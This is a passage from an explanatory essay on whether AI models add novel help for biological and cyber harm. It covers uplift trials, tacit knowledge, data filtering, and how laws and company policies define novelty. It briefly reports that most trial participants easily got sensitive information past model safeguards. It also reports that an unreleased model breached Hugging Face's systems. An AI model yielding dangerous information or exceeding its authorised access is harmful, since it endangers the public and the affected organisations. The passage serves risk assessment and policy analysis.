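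Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to work on entirely at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background did some tasks with models and others without. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked either with models or without, mostly on one task each. The models available included several of the leading ones at the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

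Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. Models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of help carries over to laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with leading models from three companies. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

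Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers had expected 40% of the model group and 19% of the internet group to complete them. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

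The model group did better on less demanding measures. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the internet group. Combining the results for all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range includes a slight reduction. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

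The results of the two large trials are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with work by hand. Together, the trials count against the premise that presenting public knowledge again adds nothing, since both groups in each trial could search the same internet. They also show that a high score on written questions does not reliably indicate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

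Both trials mainly used models from the first half of 2025. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that they and a colleague had examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which materials to use. Newer models were more accurate. Participants might therefore do better today, though more accurate answers to old questions don't show what people can do with them.

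Trials are also changing what they compare a model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial that compared a version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Novices used one model or the other to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledged that the sample was small and included an extreme result. Comparing two models cannot by itself show what either adds to an internet search.

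Comparing each model with the last one released can also hide a large change. If every new model helps people 10% more than its predecessor, each release adds little, but ten releases multiply the help by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Developers can avoid this by adding a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. The comparison with the last release is still the better guide to whether withholding a single model would prevent any harm, because people could use models that are already available instead.

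### Knowledge that is not in the text

The best explanation for the laboratory result may be that text leaves out much of what a person needs to know. Tacit knowledge is skill acquired through practice and working with others, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If public sources do not contain it, a model that recombines them cannot supply it. James Frank made a similar point about the Livermore experiment when he said that many people after the war believed a few stolen pages could pass the secret of the atomic bomb to another country, whereas most technical people thought transferring understanding was much harder.

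The laboratory trial gives this objection some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. People who used models more did not succeed more often. The model group's confidence that the models were helping fell during the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

But the same trial weakens the objection in one respect. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which was supposed to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement. If the models gave wrong advice about materials, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, some failures came from errors that better models can correct.

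In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further. They argue that some forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity workers should not rely on inexperience for protection. The need for tacit knowledge also protects only against people who lack it. A person with some training can ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, so trials on novices may miss the people models help most.

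Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments and direct the equipment. Users of such a laboratory need less practical skill. But AutoDNA still depended on the tacit knowledge of its staff, who built it, prepared its materials and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and Turner points out that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

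### A newly found security flaw

The premise accepted so far, that models only recombine public sources, is harder to defend in computer security. One common type of flaw is a missing check on whether a user has permission to see a file. Textbooks describe this type of flaw, but its presence in a particular place in a particular program may be unknown even to the people who wrote the program. A model that finds it has found a new fact that an attacker needs.

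The flaw was already implicit in the program's code, which may be public, in the same sense that the factors of 2^67 − 1 were implicit in the number before Frank Cole found them. If everything that follows from public sources counts as public knowledge, we can still say that the model only recombined public knowledge. But then it is very implausible that presenting public knowledge adds no danger, because an undiscovered flaw is much less dangerous than one that an attacker knows about. The reassuring argument works only if "public" includes what follows from people's statements in the premise about recombination, but only what people have already stated in the premise about danger.

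Current models can do this kind of work. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run and did original security research along the way. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error, so the result does not show that they would succeed as reliably against a well-defended company.

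The gap between written advice and physical skill offers less protection in computer security, because a program can carry out the steps itself and the computer immediately shows whether each one worked. Defenders can use the same methods to find flaws and repair them, so the effect on risk depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair. Biological hazards are rarely this easy to remove once they are known.

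### Does removing dangerous text remove the ability?

If models get dangerous abilities from public text, developers might prevent this by leaving that text out of the training corpus. Anyone could still get the material elsewhere, but they would have to find, select and combine it themselves. Two attempts, one in biology and one in computer security, had quite different results.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and did so much better than models protected after pretraining by earlier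 methods. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed.

Moonshot tried something similar in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the restrictions amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could increase hacking. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, after which it could no longer monitor or block misuse, so it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

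Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Most of the improvement did not depend on the text Moonshot took out.

General skill could account for much of the jump in score. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its posttraining, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Attacking a program requires many of the same skills as repairing one, such as reading code, testing a guess and trying again after a failure. As with the five-step problems discussed earlier, small improvements on each step could produce a large jump in the score without any new text about attacks. If each test problem took five such steps, a model that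 got each step right 80% of the time would score about 33%, and one that got each step right 96% of the time would score about 81%.

Inference could explain some of the remaining ability. Descriptions of how to repair a flaw imply what an attacker could have done with it, and programming manuals warn against mistakes that attackers exploit. Models can sometimes work out a missing fact from hints in many documents, as in the experiment with the unnamed city. Or the model might reason while it works on a problem, by reading the target program and writing out its consequences. Filtering cannot easily prevent either kind of inference without removing ordinary material about programming and defence.

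A simpler explanation is that the model still had some of the material to draw on. If the new model kept its predecessor's base, as Maier describes, removing material from later training would not have erased what the base had already learned. The filter may also have missed some documents. Moonshot's figures do not show how much general skill, inference and leftover text each contributed.

Several differences between the biology models and Moonshot's could explain why filtering worked better on the biology models. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the corpus before pretraining began, so their models were never trained on most of the material. Many biological facts also cannot be worked out by general reasoning, such as the result of an experiment the model has not read about, whereas a flaw in a program follows from its code. Finally, Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the biology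 models, and a much more capable model might infer more from the text that a filter leaves behind.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training the same large model twice from scratch, once with the dangerous material and once without it. The developer would then test both versions on facts that appeared only in the removed documents, and on finding flaws in programs written after the corpus was complete. If filtering removed particular knowledge but left general skill intact, the filtered model would do much worse than the unfiltered one on the factual questions but almost as well at finding the flaws.

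## How laws and company safety policies use novelty

Just as Moonshot had to decide which text was dangerous enough to remove from its training data, lawmakers and other AI companies have to decide which kinds of help from a model count as a serious danger. Most of their rules refer to novelty in some way. Some compare a model's output with public sources, while others compare what people can do with and without the model.

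### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most powerful models (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

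The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if the information is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't treat information as public just because a competitor's chatbot provides it. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a cyberattack a model carries out itself, even if every technique in the attack comes from a textbook. The exclusion reduces what developers have to assess and report, but it doesn't permit or forbid any output.

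An earlier version of the clause appeared in SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. As introduced, that bill covered models that could enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without them. The version the legislature passed excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than such a model. SB 53 leaves out the ordinary person and the word "reasonably", so it doesn't specify who has to be able to get the information, or how easily. Under SB 1047, a thesis that only a specialist would know how to find might not have counted as public.

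The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists the exclusion among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. There is also a case for the exclusion on its merits, based on marginal risk. Without the exclusion, developers might have to report on text available in any library. Searching for an existing source is also much cheaper than running a trial to measure uplift.

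The objection to excluding publicly accessible information is that combining it can itself be dangerous, and the committee's analysis contains evidence for this. The committee describes language models as synthesising expertise from different fields and making it accessible, which could help untrained people cause harm. It cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. If "publicly accessible" covers anything a person could assemble from published work, the exclusion could remove much of this help from the definition.

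New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had no such exclusion. When another person caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines weapons risks as those that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the EU code and SB 53, uses the same definition. A good summary of public facts could lower a barrier, so an output could meet this definition even if it draws only on public sources.

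### Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents, so it does not adopt California's exclusion. It has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons.

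A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. Although the weapon is already known and every relevant fact may be in print, it would be new for people with so little training to succeed.

A model reaches the novel threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The weapon must also be one for which the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists if it had, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. According to the policy's footnotes, "a small number" might mean hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

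"Novel" therefore describes the weapon, not the text the model outputs. A model could reach this threshold by combining published methods as well as the specialists do. But it could fall short, even after proposing a completely new weapon, if the team still needed a specialist to test the design and make it work. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. A threshold it added in March 2025 concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes.

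### OpenAI's "net new" risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a type of risk most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk is "net new". A risk is net new if existing tools, such as those available in 2021, are not enough to cause the outcome without the most advanced AI. The definition takes account of the attacker, the scale and the cost, so a risk can be net new if one person can now afford a harmful task that once required a funded laboratory.

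A serious risk can be excluded from the framework for failing any one of the five criteria. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't meet them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the framework's High level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical level if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to equipment, complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Governments already regulate many known threats, so a model could reach the Critical level in the second way without producing anything new.

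The year chosen for a fixed baseline affects what counts as new help. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the chatbots of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give is therefore new under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's. Although OpenAI's baseline is fixed, its framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

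OpenAI plans to change the framework. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating because Astra could find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

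OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test that measures novelty directly. A model has to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately.

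### When a collection of unclassified facts becomes secret

American secrecy rules cover some recombinations of unclassified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

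Suppose a military supply office orders cold-weather clothing, small boats and maps of one coast. Each order may be harmless by itself, but together they could reveal where an operation will take place. Even a long alphabetical list of everything the office bought in a year might reveal no such connection. The connection is what is new compared with the separate items.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not restrict chatbot answers based on public sources. But it offers a middle course between treating all collections of information as harmless and treating them all as dangerous.

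### One source, fifty sources and an unstated conclusion

Suppose a model can reliably produce three kinds of output about a serious hazard. The first is a passage close to a single public source. The second combines fifty public sources, none of which contains the whole account. The third is a conclusion that follows from public sources but appears in none of them. The table shows whether each could count towards the danger that a rule covers.

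| Rule | Reference point | Close to one source | Synthesis of fifty sources | Unstated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's exclusion | public sources other than foundation models | no | unclear | probably |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | people with a basic technical background | unlikely | if it helps them significantly | if it helps them significantly |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team with 2023 AI | no | if it replaces a specialist | if it replaces a specialist |
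| OpenAI, High | a novice with 2021 tools | unlikely | if the help is meaningful | if the threat is known |
| Classification of compilations | the separate items | no | if it reveals a connection | if its release would do damage |

The rules mostly give the same result for the passage close to one source, but the source's publication date can make them differ. If the source appeared in 2024, SB 53 excludes the passage. The passage could still count towards OpenAI's High level, because a novice with only the tools of 2021 could not have read the source.

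It is unclear whether SB 53's exclusion covers the synthesis, because the law doesn't define "information" or "substantially similar form". The exclusion applies if each fact is a separate piece of information, since all the facts are public, but not if the information is the whole account, since no source has that in a similar form. The clause refers to "a source", which might suggest that one source must contain everything, as in the patent test for novelty, but SB 53 is part of California's Business and Professions Code, where the singular generally includes the plural.

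The meaning of "form" is just as uncertain. Fifty technical papers and a plain guide based on them might contain the same facts, but a beginner might be able to use only the guide. The guide falls outside the exclusion if "form" includes organisation and difficulty, and probably inside it if "form" means little more than content. Copyright courts also look for substantial similarity, but their approach offers limited help because they compare expression and leave facts unprotected, while the danger here comes mainly from the facts.

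Selection can also help when no statement is new. Suppose the fifty sources disagree on ten points and give two versions of each. A reader who chose at random would get all ten right about once in 1,024 (2^10) tries. A model that chooses correctly saves the reader most of that work, even though every statement in its answer was already published. If the exclusion applies to each fact separately, it doesn't account for this help.

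OpenAI's compliance document leaves the matter unsettled. One of its examples of the lowest tier of weapons risk is gathering public information "within distinct domains". An example at the next tier is accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. Such information may still be publicly accessible, so that higher tier may include help that SB 53 excludes. A developer that adopts the more generous reading of SB 53 also has some legal protection. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

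The unstated conclusion is more likely to count under SB 53, since no source states it in any form. Easy inferences are the exception. If two documents give the times for each leg of a train journey, one could argue that the total is already accessible in a substantially similar form. That argument is much harder to make for the factors of 2^67 − 1, although they follow just as strictly from the number. The effort needed to reach a conclusion seems more relevant than whether the sources entail it, but SB 53 does not mention effort.

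An unreported security flaw in public code is a conclusion of this kind. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to it, but SB 53 may still not cover the risk. If a model describes the flaw to a person who then plans and directs the attack, the model hasn't helped with one of the listed weapons, and it hasn't clearly carried out an attack without human oversight. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations, regardless of who directs the attack.
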